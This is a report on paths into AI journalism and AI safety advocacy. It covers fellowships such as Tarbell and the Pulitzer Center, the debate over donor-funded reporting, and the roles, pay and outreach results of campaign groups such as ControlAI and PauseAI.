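In 2023 Tarbell chose 5 fellows from more than 950 candidates, or about one in 190. By October 2025 it was hiring someone whose duties would include vetting more than 2,000 applications, according to *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (2025), a post by an employee. Even with 20 places, it would accept only about one applicant in 100. The Allbritton Journalism Institute (2026), which trains political reporters in Washington, took 12 people from more than 600, or about one in 50.

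A strong candidate probably has better odds than these ratios, because an online form attracts many applicants with little chance. The ratios are still too low for anyone to count on winning a place when planning a career change.

The best public record of what fellows did next is Tarbell's appeal for 2024 funding, which covers the first cohort. Tarbell had placed three of the five fellows at *Time* and one at Coda, a news site, and had supported the fifth in freelancing for *The New Yorker*. *Time* then hired one fellow and the news company Semafor hired another. A third got philanthropic funding to report on AI risk, and a fourth had an article on intimate partner violence coming out in *The New Yorker*.

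So at least four of the five were still in journalism soon after the fellowship. Only one of the four planned to concentrate on AI, but the programme covered several global problems until 2024, when it narrowed to AI. The first cohort is therefore a poor guide to what happens to people who train as AI reporters. Tarbell does not appear to have published a similar account of later cohorts, so the share of AI fellows who stayed in journalism is unknown.

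At the time, Tarbell gave a 60% chance that at least one of the five 2024 fellows would be at a major newsroom five years later and spending at least a fifth of their writing on AI. If each fellow had the same chance, independently of the others, that is about 17% per person, so even the organisers did not expect most fellows to become AI reporters at major newsrooms. The figure should be higher today, because the job market has improved since then and Tarbell's fellows now include people with long careers behind them.

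### What outsiders make of the fellows

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety research company Apollo Research, has answered questions from several Tarbell journalists. In a September 2025 comment collected by Manifund, he wrote that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but asked better questions and wrote better articles. They had read the paper they were asking about, made far fewer factual errors than he was used to, and pressed him on the limits of the work. He added that by "better" he did not mean that they agreed with him.

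This is rare first-hand evidence about the quality of the reporting, but it comes from one researcher who was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell and who mostly saw articles about his own field. An executive whose company the fellows had investigated might have rated them differently.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was less sure that Tarbell needed more money. In November 2025 he wrote that there was already a lot of technology reporting, with more every day, and wondered "if people trying to do this even need fellowships". He still thought journalism needed to improve, called Tarbell "pretty unique", and said he would be fine with donors giving it much more. The Manifund regrantor Marcus Abramovitch liked the reporters but worried that Tarbell was growing too fast and not very cheaply, though he admitted he hadn't done many calculations.

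Mowshowitz's doubt is compatible with Hashim's claim that a lack of money was the main obstacle, because they were talking about different things. Mowshowitz reads AI news for a living and never runs out of it, while Hashim was thinking of stories that take a reporter weeks or months. The advertisements from 2026 suggest that newsrooms will pay well for experienced AI reporters without help from donors, but they are much weaker evidence about whether newsrooms would train beginners. A fellowship therefore probably makes more difference to someone with two years' experience than to someone with eight, which counts somewhat against Tarbell's move towards senior people.

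Tarbell could test whether its fellowship leads people to cover AI by comparing fellows with the candidates who just missed out. If most of the runners-up were covering AI three years later anyway, the fellowship would mainly be helping people who didn't need it. Tarbell has the list of finalists, so the comparison would be cheap.

### The Pulitzer Center's fellowship

The Pulitzer Center, a US nonprofit that funds reporting around the world, runs an AI Accountability Fellowship that gives each journalist up to $25,000 over ten months, plus training and mentoring. The nine members of the 2026-27 cohort work in nine countries, including Jordan, Malawi, Indonesia and Colombia. They are investigating data centre construction, the models governments use to make decisions, and surveillance.

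The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and of capturing the media through grants. It calls for reporting on the "real and current impact" of AI. People who share this view argue that talk of extinction flatters the companies by making their products sound immensely powerful, and draws attention away from people AI systems already harm. Those who worry about extinction reply that reporters who wait for the worst harms to happen will be too late to help prevent them.

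The two programmes overlap more than this argument implies. Tarbell's employee explained that editors want stories about ordinary AI topics much more than stories about extinction, so Tarbell funds many stories on ordinary topics. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has hosted Tarbell fellows and also employs one of the nine Pulitzer fellows. Both camps also worry about governments that use AI to watch their opponents, because this could be an early sign of a dangerous concentration of power.

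The jobs are quite different, though. The Pulitzer Center encourages experienced journalists to apply, and its fellows already have an outlet for their work and spend the ten months on a particular investigation. The money is a third of Tarbell's lowest rate, so in London or New York it could supplement a salary but not replace one, though it goes much further in Lilongwe. The programme is also very small. Its first four cohorts had 35 fellows, who reported in 29 countries, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network*.

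Investigations supported by the centre have had some concrete results. After the Brazilian outlet Núcleo published one, Meta removed 14 Instagram profiles carrying AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Another, into how the owner of Tinder and Hinge dealt with users accused of sexual assault, led to a shareholder lawsuit. The centre chose to publicise these successes, so they don't show how often investigations lead to nothing.

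From 2026, each fellow must also write an "impact plan" for getting the findings to the communities and policymakers who could use them. Some journalists would enjoy this, but others would feel it brought them too close to campaigning.

### Grants, residencies and specialist outlets

Reporters who don't want to move or leave their job can apply for a grant for a single story. In summer 2026 Tarbell offered $1,000 to $20,000, according to Roush's *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (2026). Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world could apply to cover subjects such as AI companies, AI in China, military uses and jobs. Under the 2025 rules, reporters could apply before finding a publisher, but Tarbell would not release the money without a letter of interest from an editor, according to GFMD's *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*.

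Tarbell's grants can pay for a journalist's time. The Pulitzer Center's equivalent, described in *AI Reporting Grants*, covers direct costs such as travel but not salaries or equipment. This difference can decide whether a project is possible for a freelancer, because a grant that covers $8,000 of travel for a three-month investigation still leaves them without an income for those months.

Tarbell also has residencies for experienced journalists who want time to learn the subject. Hashim described a cryptocurrency reporter who used a residency to find sources and study AI before switching beats. Another resident was going to cover AI in China, which Hashim thought most newsrooms neglected. In October 2026 Tarbell added a $10 million fund for newsrooms (Roush 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

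Specialist outlets offer another way in. One of the larger ones is The Information, which covers the technology business for paying subscribers. In its job advertisement *AI Reporter, Applications* (2025), it claimed 700,000 active readers and said it had plenty of capital. Its reporters write for people who already know the industry, so they can skip the basic explanations that a national newspaper would need.

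Transformer began much smaller. In January 2025 Hashim was writing it as a Tarbell journalist in residence alongside his work on grants. Its weekly digest gave most stories a sentence or less so that policymakers, journalists and people in the industry could catch up quickly. He used the rest of his time for original reporting and analysis. Outlets like this can give reporters a knowledgeable audience early in their careers. Most have small staffs, so there may be no legal department to check a risky story and nobody to take over when a reporter is ill.

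### Programmes that pay newsrooms to use AI

A search for "AI journalism fellowship" will also turn up programmes that pay newsrooms to use AI rather than to report on it. The Lenfest Institute for Journalism, a nonprofit that supports local news, runs one of the largest. In September 2026 OpenAI committed another $10 million to it, half in cash and half in credits for OpenAI's products, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. OpenAI is the only funder of this round.

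Lenfest's fellows tend to be engineers. One of the two at ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, was a software engineer who had built reporting tools at *The Washington Post*. The American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news, has a similar program. Its *From experimentation to action* lists 28 newsrooms that received grants to develop AI tools. These can be good jobs for people who like building software, but they won't give a reporter many articles to show an employer like *The New York Times*.

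The Pulitzer Center's Machine Learning Reporting Grants pay journalists to use machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, to investigate any subject. Reporters have used the grants to map the spread of gold mines in the Amazon and to find out which companies were buying up family houses in North Carolina.

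## Whether donor-funded AI reporting can be independent

### The NBC News dispute

In October 2025 NBC News ran a story by a Tarbell fellow about legal threats that OpenAI had sent to nonprofits critical of it. During its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI had served some critics with subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes the subpoena to Encode, a campaign group that helped draft California's SB 53. OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether the group had contact with Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode called this intimidation and said Musk had no involvement with the group. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the accusation and said the company was preserving evidence for the Musk case.

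The Future of Life Institute, one of the critics in the story, had helped fund Tarbell. Tani reported that OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the work, not by the work itself, and that NBC added its disclosure without drawing attention to it.

Semafor, where Tani is media editor, asked OpenAI about its complaint, but the company declined to discuss it. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and the parent company of The Verge stressed that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. But accelerationists and their allies believe newsrooms are accepting free labour and, in return, tilting their coverage towards one ideology.

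Tani sided more with the critics, but conceded that fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tani argued that, with trust in the media at a record low, editors "may want to think twice" about journalists whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view on the story. Semafor itself took on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading thinker on media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

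OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, because readers of the original version could not have known that one of the groups in the dispute had helped fund the reporter's employer. But nobody has produced evidence that the money changed the story, and the institute's $150,000 is only about 0.6% of what Tarbell had received by autumn 2026. Coefficient Giving matters more, because it is Tarbell's main funder and has an interest in far more AI stories.

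### What an editorial firewall can and cannot block

An editorial firewall is a rule that funders have no say in what reporters cover or how they cover it. Many nonprofit outlets use wording from the Institute for Nonprofit News, a membership body. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* follows that wording. It says that the outlet keeps full authority over its content and that donors have "no right of review or influence".

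Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, describes two firewalls at Tarbell, one between donors and Tarbell's work and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. It seems unlikely that the Future of Life Institute planted the OpenAI story, because it would have had to get past both firewalls and then persuade an NBC editor to run it.

Firewalls do much less to limit choices made before any story exists, because funders can make those choices without contacting an editor. A donor can decide to fund more reporters on AI rather than on local courts. An organisation such as Tarbell then decides whom to train, what to teach them, and whose second year to pay for.

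Tarbell has been open about wanting to change what newsrooms pay attention to. In its 2025 appeal to donors on Manifund, it argued that newsrooms would probably fail to cover AI with enough urgency, partly because many journalists doubted that AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it. Tarbell attributed this doubt largely to how few of them had engaged deeply with the evidence. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team that understood AI's dangers well. In its recruiting post, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, it told applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which is close to a description of advocacy. Manifund files several small gifts to Tarbell under "Advocacy" in its grants database, although that label is Manifund's own.

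Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But if the people choosing fellows think scepticism usually comes from not having read the evidence, they may in good faith mark a sceptic down on understanding, without considering ideology. Tarbell could address this worry by publishing its scoring criteria or putting a few well-informed sceptics on the selection panel.

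These choices matter more on a small beat. Tarbell had 16 fellows in its 2025 class, up from seven the year before. Hashim had guessed that the world had about 20 full-time AI reporters. Even if there were several times that many, Tarbell was supplying a noticeable share of them. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived, so outside money was funding one reporting job there while NBC cut others. Tarbell told donors that 42% of its former full-time fellows had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Some of the others had stayed at their host newsroom for another year at Tarbell's expense.

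The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the critics' case. The newspaper reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It did not say how often these subjects came up, or compare the fellows with other AI reporters. Any technology desk might run many of the stories it listed, which covered deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres. The Examiner also pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors a reason to prefer negative stories regardless of who funds the reporting.

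An outlet can bar its funders from influencing stories and still have a viewpoint, as Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, does. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that its funders do not choose, review or influence stories. It also says that AI may soon reshape society and could pose large risks, and that Transformer covers AI "through that lens". Because Transformer admits this bias, readers can allow for it. Transformer has also published work that was awkward for its own side, such as its argument that AI safety super PACs should be more open about their donors.

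### What research on foundation-funded news has found

Researchers studying other kinds of foundation-funded journalism have mostly found this indirect sort of influence. The best-known study, *Foundation funding and the boundaries of journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019), covers international news and is based on 74 interviews with people at the most active foundations, at intermediary organisations and at the outlets they supported. Ten of these were with foundation representatives, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *How philanthropy affects the shape of nonprofit journalism*.

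Scott and colleagues concluded that foundations were unintentionally changing journalism by drawing reporters towards explanatory work with measurable outcomes, in a few subjects that matched the foundations' priorities. In City, University of London's *Foundation funding changes international reporting*, the researchers said that very few of the nonprofit outlets they spoke to would survive without this money, but they worried that "a handful of foundations", rather than journalists, were shaping the work. They advised journalists to think about what kind of reporting they wanted to do as well as how to protect their independence.

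Patrick Ferrucci and Jacob Nelson found more direct pressure in the United States through 40 interviews with foundation staff and journalists at online nonprofit newsrooms. They summarised the results in the Columbia Journalism Review. They compared foundations to twentieth-century advertisers, except that foundation money often came on condition of some editorial influence. One journalist said that keeping the money would mean having to "reinvent this place every year or so". Others felt they had to keep chasing new technology because foundations liked to pay for it. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Does nonprofit journalism have a firewall between news and funding* noted that journalists also took on extra work, such as speaking at conferences and writing about the grant.

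A larger survey from 2023 is more reassuring about what happens to individual stories. It had responses from 129 funders and 431 news organisations, according to Nieman Lab's *More funding is flowing to local journalism and for-profit newsrooms, study finds* (2023). The figures below come from Media Impact Funders (2023), a network of foundations that helped run the survey.

| Who answered | What they said | Share |
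|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit newsrooms | Funders did not see work before publication | 92% |
| Nonprofit newsrooms | They never make editorial changes because of funders' input | 70% |
| Nonprofit newsrooms | They have a policy on disclosing funders | 68% |
| Nonprofit newsrooms | They have written guidelines on whose money they accept | 48% |
| For-profit newsrooms | They disclose at least some donors | 46% |
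| Funders | They never discuss work in progress with grantees | 45% |

Given the gap between 92% and 70%, some newsrooms that never showed a funder a draft apparently still changed something because of what the funder said. Newsrooms have an obvious reason to understate such changes, so the true share that never make them may be below 70%. The share with a disclosure policy had risen from 50% in 2015, but the share with written guidelines on whose money to accept had barely changed from 45%. NORC, the research organisation that carried out the survey, adds in *Journalism and Philanthropy* that many funders pay for journalism on subjects where they also do policy work, so Coefficient's position in AI is fairly common.

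None of this research focused on AI reporting, and Lincoln's (2025) review described the scholarship on journalism philanthropy as limited. Interviews can show how foundations influence newsrooms, but they are a poor measure of how much. The outlets in the two interview studies also differ from most of Tarbell's partners. A small nonprofit may close if its foundation stops funding it, so its editor has to consider the foundation's preferences. NBC and Bloomberg would lose little if Tarbell left. A fellow at a big commercial newsroom is probably protected more by having an editor whose salary doesn't depend on Tarbell, as the fellow's does, than by any written firewall.

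Someone could test this fairly easily. Readers who did not know who wrote each story could score a sample of AI stories by fellows and by other reporters at the same newsrooms, recording the subject, the sources and how critical each story was of AI companies and of safety groups. If the two sets looked alike, critics could argue only that donors had increased the amount of AI coverage, a charge many journalists would readily accept.

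### Tarbell's $10 million fund

A rich host newsroom offers less protection against donor influence when the donor pays the newsroom itself. In October 2026 Tarbell announced it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms, new media ventures and series by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement".

Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though Tarbell may make a few multimillion-dollar ones. Abu-Fadel said its earlier, much smaller grants totaled about $400,000 over four years. That total can hardly include fellows' pay, which could have cost $800,000 for the 2025 class alone. The increase is still very large, since as recently as September 2025 Tarbell was planning a pilot of only $500,000 for this kind of grant.

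The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a free, twice-weekly video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, former hosts of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, make with the US public broadcaster NPR. Another $250,000 went to NPR's Power and Influence team to expand its reporting on AI, money and politics. According to Roush, other newsrooms can apply until 11 December 2026, and grantees make all editorial decisions.

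Tarbell has published a list of the subjects it most wants to fund reporting on, including the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy in the US, UK and EU, AI incidents, China and jobs. An editor who wants $300,000 will naturally propose something on this list, so Tarbell would not have to break its firewall to get the coverage it wants. But the list is broad and includes AI's "transformative potential", so a newsroom could use the money for hopeful stories about medicine. Crosson said the fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives.

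The announcement seems to have drawn little public argument so far. Roose told Semafor that Newton had previously worked with Tarbell through the newsletter *Platformer*, and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions. His account is useful, but his show had just received the money. Abu-Fadel thought that Tarbell's ties to the safety movement raised questions about how it separates its own interests from the journalism, and that its later grantees would show how broadly it was willing to spend. A harder test would be an application to investigate Coefficient Giving or the anonymous money behind pro-safety super PACs, both of which fall under lobbying and campaign finance.

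Tarbell has shown that it will turn down money, at least in small amounts. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 raised through Manifund's website because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That was about 0.1% of all the money Tarbell had received, and it could hardly afford to refuse Coefficient's funding.

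### OpenAI's gifts to journalism

OpenAI is also a large donor to journalism. It gave the American Journalism Project $5 million and $5 million in software credits in 2023, and later promised a further $5 million and $3 million in credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. Its $10 million commitment to the Lenfest Institute in September 2026 brings the total to $28 million, of which $15 million is cash. This is slightly more than Tarbell has received from all its funders since 2022, even without OpenAI's earlier support for Lenfest.

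Tom Rubin, who runs OpenAI's work with publishers, told Axios that these partnerships fit the company's mission and demonstrate "that the technology can benefit society". OpenAI (2026) lists many others. The company is giving more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions to students and faculty at two American journalism schools, has supported a training programme that reached over 165 newsrooms outside the US, and helped launch a journalism ethics initiative at New York University.

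These gifts mostly pay for engineers, software and training, so they have little direct effect on who covers AI, but they may influence coverage in other ways. Suppose a local paper has built its archive search and fundraising tools on OpenAI's software, and an OpenAI grant pays its engineer. Its reporter can still investigate a data centre that serves OpenAI, but the publisher could lose that support, and everyone in the newsroom knows it. A publisher might reply that papers have always reported on their advertisers, and that local news badly needs the money. Gifts have also not ended the news industry's conflict with OpenAI, since *The New York Times* and eight papers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing the company over copyright.

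The Pulitzer Center accuses large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of promoting talk of extinction, but the two accusations apply to different donors. OpenAI's journalism grants promote AI as a useful tool. The money for reporters who take extinction seriously comes mainly from Coefficient and other donors that OpenAI's allies regard as opponents. However, some company leaders have warned about extinction themselves, so the Pulitzer Center's complaint about their public statements doesn't depend on who funds journalism.

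The Pulitzer Center also has donors with views of their own, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, which help pay for its AI work. Its new fellows attend workshops with civil society groups on how to "work together to hold accountable" the people and companies behind AI systems, which brings reporters closer to campaigners than anything in Tarbell's published rules. An editor who objects to Tarbell's money because its donors have a cause should probably ask the same questions about the Pulitzer Center's donors.

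It helps that these funders disagree with each other. If a beat has several rival funders and many reporters whose salaries don't come from donors, its coverage as a whole can stay reliable even when one funder is biased.

### What to disclose and what to get in writing

Evan Smith, the former chief executive of *The Texas Tribune*, a nonprofit news site, told the Columbia Journalism Review that journalists are now "obligated to show our work". A reporter paid with outside money can do this most simply by disclosing the funding in the story. In the NBC case, the disclosure could have been "The Tarbell Center, which pays this reporter's salary, receives money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in this article." It should appear near the top of the story from the day of publication, because a note added only after a complaint looks like an admission of fault, even when the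 reporting is sound.

Axios offers a reasonable model for disclosure. At the end of its story about OpenAI's gift, Axios said that OpenAI licenses part of the Axios archive, helps fund Axios's expansion into several cities and provides it with AI tools. This is more informative than the word "partner" because readers learn what the money is for.

Connections through a shared funder are easier to miss. Transformer discloses when it reports on its funders or interviews someone who works for them, but its published rule does not mention other groups that the same funders support. That leaves a big gap in AI coverage, because Coefficient funds so many of the researchers and campaigners whom reporters call for comment. Reporters can look up a group in Manifund's database in a minute or two. Readers ought to know when a story's reporter and main source both depend on Coefficient, though a note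 on every passing quotation would be tiresome.

Before accepting the money, a reporter should ask for a written agreement that covers at least these points:

- The newsroom's editor assigns and approves stories, and the funder does not see drafts.
- The reporter may investigate the funder, its donors and the groups they support, and the funder cannot stop payments because of a story.
- The funder provides a current list of its donors and tells the newsroom when the list changes. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000.
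- Renewal does not depend on the subject or conclusions of the reporter's stories. If the funder wants evidence of impact, the agreement says what kind and who will collect it.
- Any extra duties, such as speaking at the funder's events, appear in the agreement with an estimate of the hours.
- Someone pays the reporter until the end of the term if the newsroom withdraws, as Semafor did.

Reporters should also tell their editors about their own finances and relationships. Transformer bars its staff from owning shares in companies they cover or funds that specialise in AI, though they may own broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company cannot cover that company directly. Freelancers don't have to follow the same rules, but they must tell their editor about any possible conflict, and the editor decides whether readers need to know.

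## Staff jobs at campaign and advocacy groups

Campaign groups hire people to argue for an opinion, whereas reporters try to keep their funders' opinions out of their work. Some groups make sharing the opinion a condition of the job. PauseAI's *Organizing Director Vacancy* (2025) requires support for an international treaty to pause AI development. ControlAI, a nonprofit with offices in London and Washington, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which its *Superintelligent AI* defines as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". ControlAI looks for staff who think that preventing human extinction is one of the best uses of their time. Someone who takes the risk seriously but thinks a ban would be a mistake could not do either job honestly.

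Most of the work falls into four jobs, though one person at a small group may do more than one of them.

### Government affairs lead

A government affairs lead meets legislators, their staff and officials to seek their support for particular measures. ControlAI calls these people policy advisers. Its *Policy Advisor*, an advertisement for its Washington office that was still open in December 2026, describes a typical day. The adviser might start by emailing dozens of congressional staffers, then help a senior colleague give a briefing over lunch, meet more congressional offices in the afternoon, and improve the briefing materials in the evening.

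A month of this produces meetings, follow-up emails and perhaps a few promises of support. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, gives the best figures. In the 16 months to May 2026, about three advisers held just over 160 meetings with British parliamentarians, or roughly ten a month between them. ControlAI's only adviser in Canada averaged about 12 a month. The British staff also supported two debates in the House of Lords and helped with an amendment to a bill, so their lower rate doesn't mean they worked less hard.

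Some government affairs jobs involve more writing. Partnership on AI is a forum for companies, academics and civil society groups, not a campaign group. Its *Global Government Engagement Lead* role includes writing a plan for each government the organisation wants to work with, drafting cooperation agreements, and answering official calls for evidence to tight deadlines.

ControlAI is interested in former congressional staffers and people with national security or media experience. It doesn't look for technical knowledge or a background in AI safety, because it has found that good recruits learn what they need quickly. It discourages applicants who mainly want to do research or write reports. In May, ControlAI's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026) stressed work with Republican members of Congress and called military or intelligence experience a strong plus. By December, ControlAI had dropped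 that emphasis and wanted people who were credible with both parties.

Applicants for ControlAI's Washington jobs send a CV, have a short screening interview and do a two-hour work task. They then have a long interview with the US director and a conversation with the chief executive. The process usually takes four to six weeks. ControlAI cannot sponsor US visas. According to ControlAI's *(UK) Policy Advisor*, the London office may help exceptional candidates with a visa, and knowledge of Westminster is useful but not essential.

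### Organising director

An organising director recruits volunteers, trains some of them to lead others, and gets many people to call their representatives or attend events. The fullest description from 2026 is *Organizing Director*, an advertisement from a new American group that had not yet announced its name. The group wanted someone to build a programme that takes supporters from a first click to hosting a house party and then to running a local team. In a month, the director might produce a training course, set up a few new local teams and organise a day for volunteers to visit legislators.

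The group asked for at least ten years of organising for unions, communities, causes or election campaigns. It wanted people who could predict how many supporters would turn out and then get that many to come. It required only a willingness to learn about AI policy. Its team came from the climate movement, civil rights groups, unions and progressive campaigns. It wanted a director with a "populist orientation" who would take on concentrated corporate power. A union organiser would suit the job better than most people who have read a lot about AI risk.

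PauseAI's version of the job, which it filled in 2025, was broader. The director ran international campaigns, supported national groups, trained volunteer leaders and helped raise money. PauseAI asked for proven experience of organising but set no minimum number of years.

Much of the organising below this level is unpaid. PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, has advertised for volunteers who know about AI governance to run local groups for five to ten hours a week.

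### Communications adviser

A communications adviser turns research and policy positions into messages for journalists, legislators and the public. In a month, the adviser might write several press releases, regular social media posts, and answers for a colleague about to go on television.

Employers increasingly want evidence that a message works. Humans in Control's *Communications Director* describes a post at a planned group that wanted someone with experience of A/B testing (showing two versions of a message to different people and comparing their responses). The group also wanted media contacts across the political spectrum and a record of keeping a subject from becoming partisan. PauseAI's *Communications Director* (2025) asks for experience in tracking how well communications perform and lists press experience as a bonus.

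ControlAI's own advertisements show the kind of choice these staff make about wording. The May advertisement opened with the "extinction risk posed by superintelligence". The December version opens with the "national security threat posed by runaway machine intelligence" and mentions extinction further down. Both describe the same campaign, but the later wording would probably sound more familiar to a member of Congress on a defence committee.

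One expert told 80,000 Hours that the field still urgently needs people who can get media coverage and hold attention online. Applicants who already have an audience have an advantage.

### Policy counsel

A policy counsel drafts bills, comments on other people's drafts, and makes sure the employer follows nonprofit and lobbying law. At a group with both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4), the counsel also checks that each pays only for work it may legally do. In a month, the counsel might mark up a bill, write a memo on an amendment, and advise on whether a planned campaign counts as lobbying.

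A UK amendment shows what drafting can involve. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled a clause, with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The draft defines an emergency as a situation reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. A minister might be unable to act in time if the definition were much narrower, but businesses would worry about being shut down after an ordinary outage if it were much broader.

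Other lawyers in the field work through the courts. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a small litigation nonprofit, runs a legal defence fund for AI whistleblowers and files briefs in other people's cases. Encode filed such a brief about OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company.

PauseAI's *Policy Director Vacancy* describes a job similar to a policy counsel's, but the applicant need not be a lawyer. PauseAI prefers a background in law, public policy or political science, along with experience in government, at a regulator or in a lobby group. It also wants examples of policies the applicant has influenced. The contract lasts 12 months, and PauseAI may extend it.

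### What the jobs pay

The table includes two more senior posts: *Campaign and Strategy Director* at Humans First and *Executive Director* at a new left-of-centre grassroots group.

| Job | Employer | Location | Advertised | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy adviser | ControlAI | Washington | 2026 | $90,000 to $160,000 |
| Policy adviser | ControlAI | London | 2026 | £60,000 to £80,000 |
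| Organising director | New group, name not public | New York or San Francisco preferred | 2026 | $150,000 to $175,000 |
| Organising director | PauseAI | Remote | 2025 | €40,000 to €60,000 |
| Communications director | PauseAI | Remote | 2025 | €40,000 to €60,000 |
| Policy director | PauseAI | London preferred | Undated | €45,000 to €60,000 |
| Campaign and strategy director | Humans First | Washington | 2026 | $160,000 to $400,000 |
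| Executive director | New grassroots group | Remote, US | 2026 | $250,000 to $300,000 |

ControlAI says most recruits in Washington start in the lower half of its salary range, which is $90,000 to $125,000. Big American newsrooms offer AI reporters somewhat more, but they usually want about five years' experience, while ControlAI will consider people early in their careers.

The two organising director jobs have similar duties, but the lowest salary offered by the new American group is about twice the highest offered by PauseAI. The American group also pays for health insurance for the director's whole family. Some of the gap reflects the ten years' experience the American group requires and the generally higher pay in America than in Europe. PauseAI is open to negotiating a shorter, 32-hour week.

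PauseAI's figures are a poor guide to what communications staff and lawyers earn at American groups. ControlAI pays advisers in Washington at least $90,000 and doesn't require a law degree, so an experienced lawyer there could probably expect more.

### The main employers

These groups differ most in how much they ask for and whom they try to persuade. Most of the descriptions below draw on 80,000 Hours' profiles.

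| Group | What it asks for | Whom it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A ban on developing superintelligence | Legislators in the UK, US, Canada and Germany, and the public |
| PauseAI | An international treaty to pause advanced AI | The public, through national and local groups |
| Encode AI | Laws on both present harms and the most advanced AI | Congress and state legislatures |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A national framework covering consumers, security and the most advanced AI, without overriding state laws | Congress and federal officials |
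| Secure AI Project | State laws on AI safety | State legislators |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Measures on national security, currently the security of AI chips | Congress and federal officials |
| Future of Life Institute | Action on extreme risks from powerful technologies | US, EU and UN policymakers, and AI companies |
| The Midas Project | Openness about companies' lobbying and broken safety promises | Journalists, the public and the companies |

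An applicant's tolerance for compromise matters as much as their opinions. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored California's SB 53, whose supporters gave up a requirement for outside audits to keep the bill from failing. The group's staff need to feel that a weaker law was worth two years of work. ControlAI's staff rarely bargain over the details of a law, but they spend their days asking for something no government has agreed to.

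The Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project focus more on companies. The institute's AI Safety Index scores AI developers on practices such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers. The Midas Project investigates how companies influence politics and when they retreat from their safety policies, so some of its work is close to reporting.

These groups have small staffs. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026, only about three of whom worked on the UK Parliament. PauseAI lists three paid executives (a chief executive, an organising director and a communications director), who coordinate a federation of local chapters.

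### ControlAI's campaign in Canada

Samuel Buteau was an AI safety scientist at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, where he worked with the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. He now leads ControlAI's work in Canada. Under his online name, Ishual (2026), he described his first year in the job in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, a post addressed to other researchers in which he calls himself a "one-man army". "Xrisk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

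Buteau held his first meeting in July 2025. By late November 2026 he had given more than 200 briefings and spent at least half an hour with each of more than 135 lawmakers, including over 100 MPs and over 20 senators. That is a little under a third of Parliament. In February 2026 he briefed 34 lawmakers, or between one and two per working day on average.

In June 2026, ControlAI published its *Campaign Statement* for Canadian lawmakers to support. The statement calls for Canada to seek an international ban on building superintelligent AI, with a way to verify that other countries comply. More than 40 lawmakers had supported it by November.

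There were about three supporters for every ten lawmakers briefed (40 for 135), and about five briefings for every supporter. These ratios are approximate because Buteau gives all the totals as minimums.

He seems to have met new lawmakers more slowly as time went on. ControlAI counted more than 120 Canadian lawmakers briefed in about the first nine months, which leaves only about 15 for the next seven. He may have spent the later months asking people he already knew to sign, and Parliament sits little in summer. He may also have met most of the lawmakers who were willing to see him. In that case, the other two-thirds of Parliament would be much harder to win over.

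The ratio of 0.3 is also weak evidence of how persuasive the briefings were. Lawmakers who agree to a half-hour briefing on superintelligence are probably more open to the concern than those who ignore the email. Some supporters may have needed no persuading, or never had a briefing. In Britain, for example, ControlAI had 125 supporters by May 2026 after just over 160 meetings, a ratio of 78%. lgonza gives a success rate of only 48.5% for politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI. The rate is lower because other supporters signed by email or before their meeting began.

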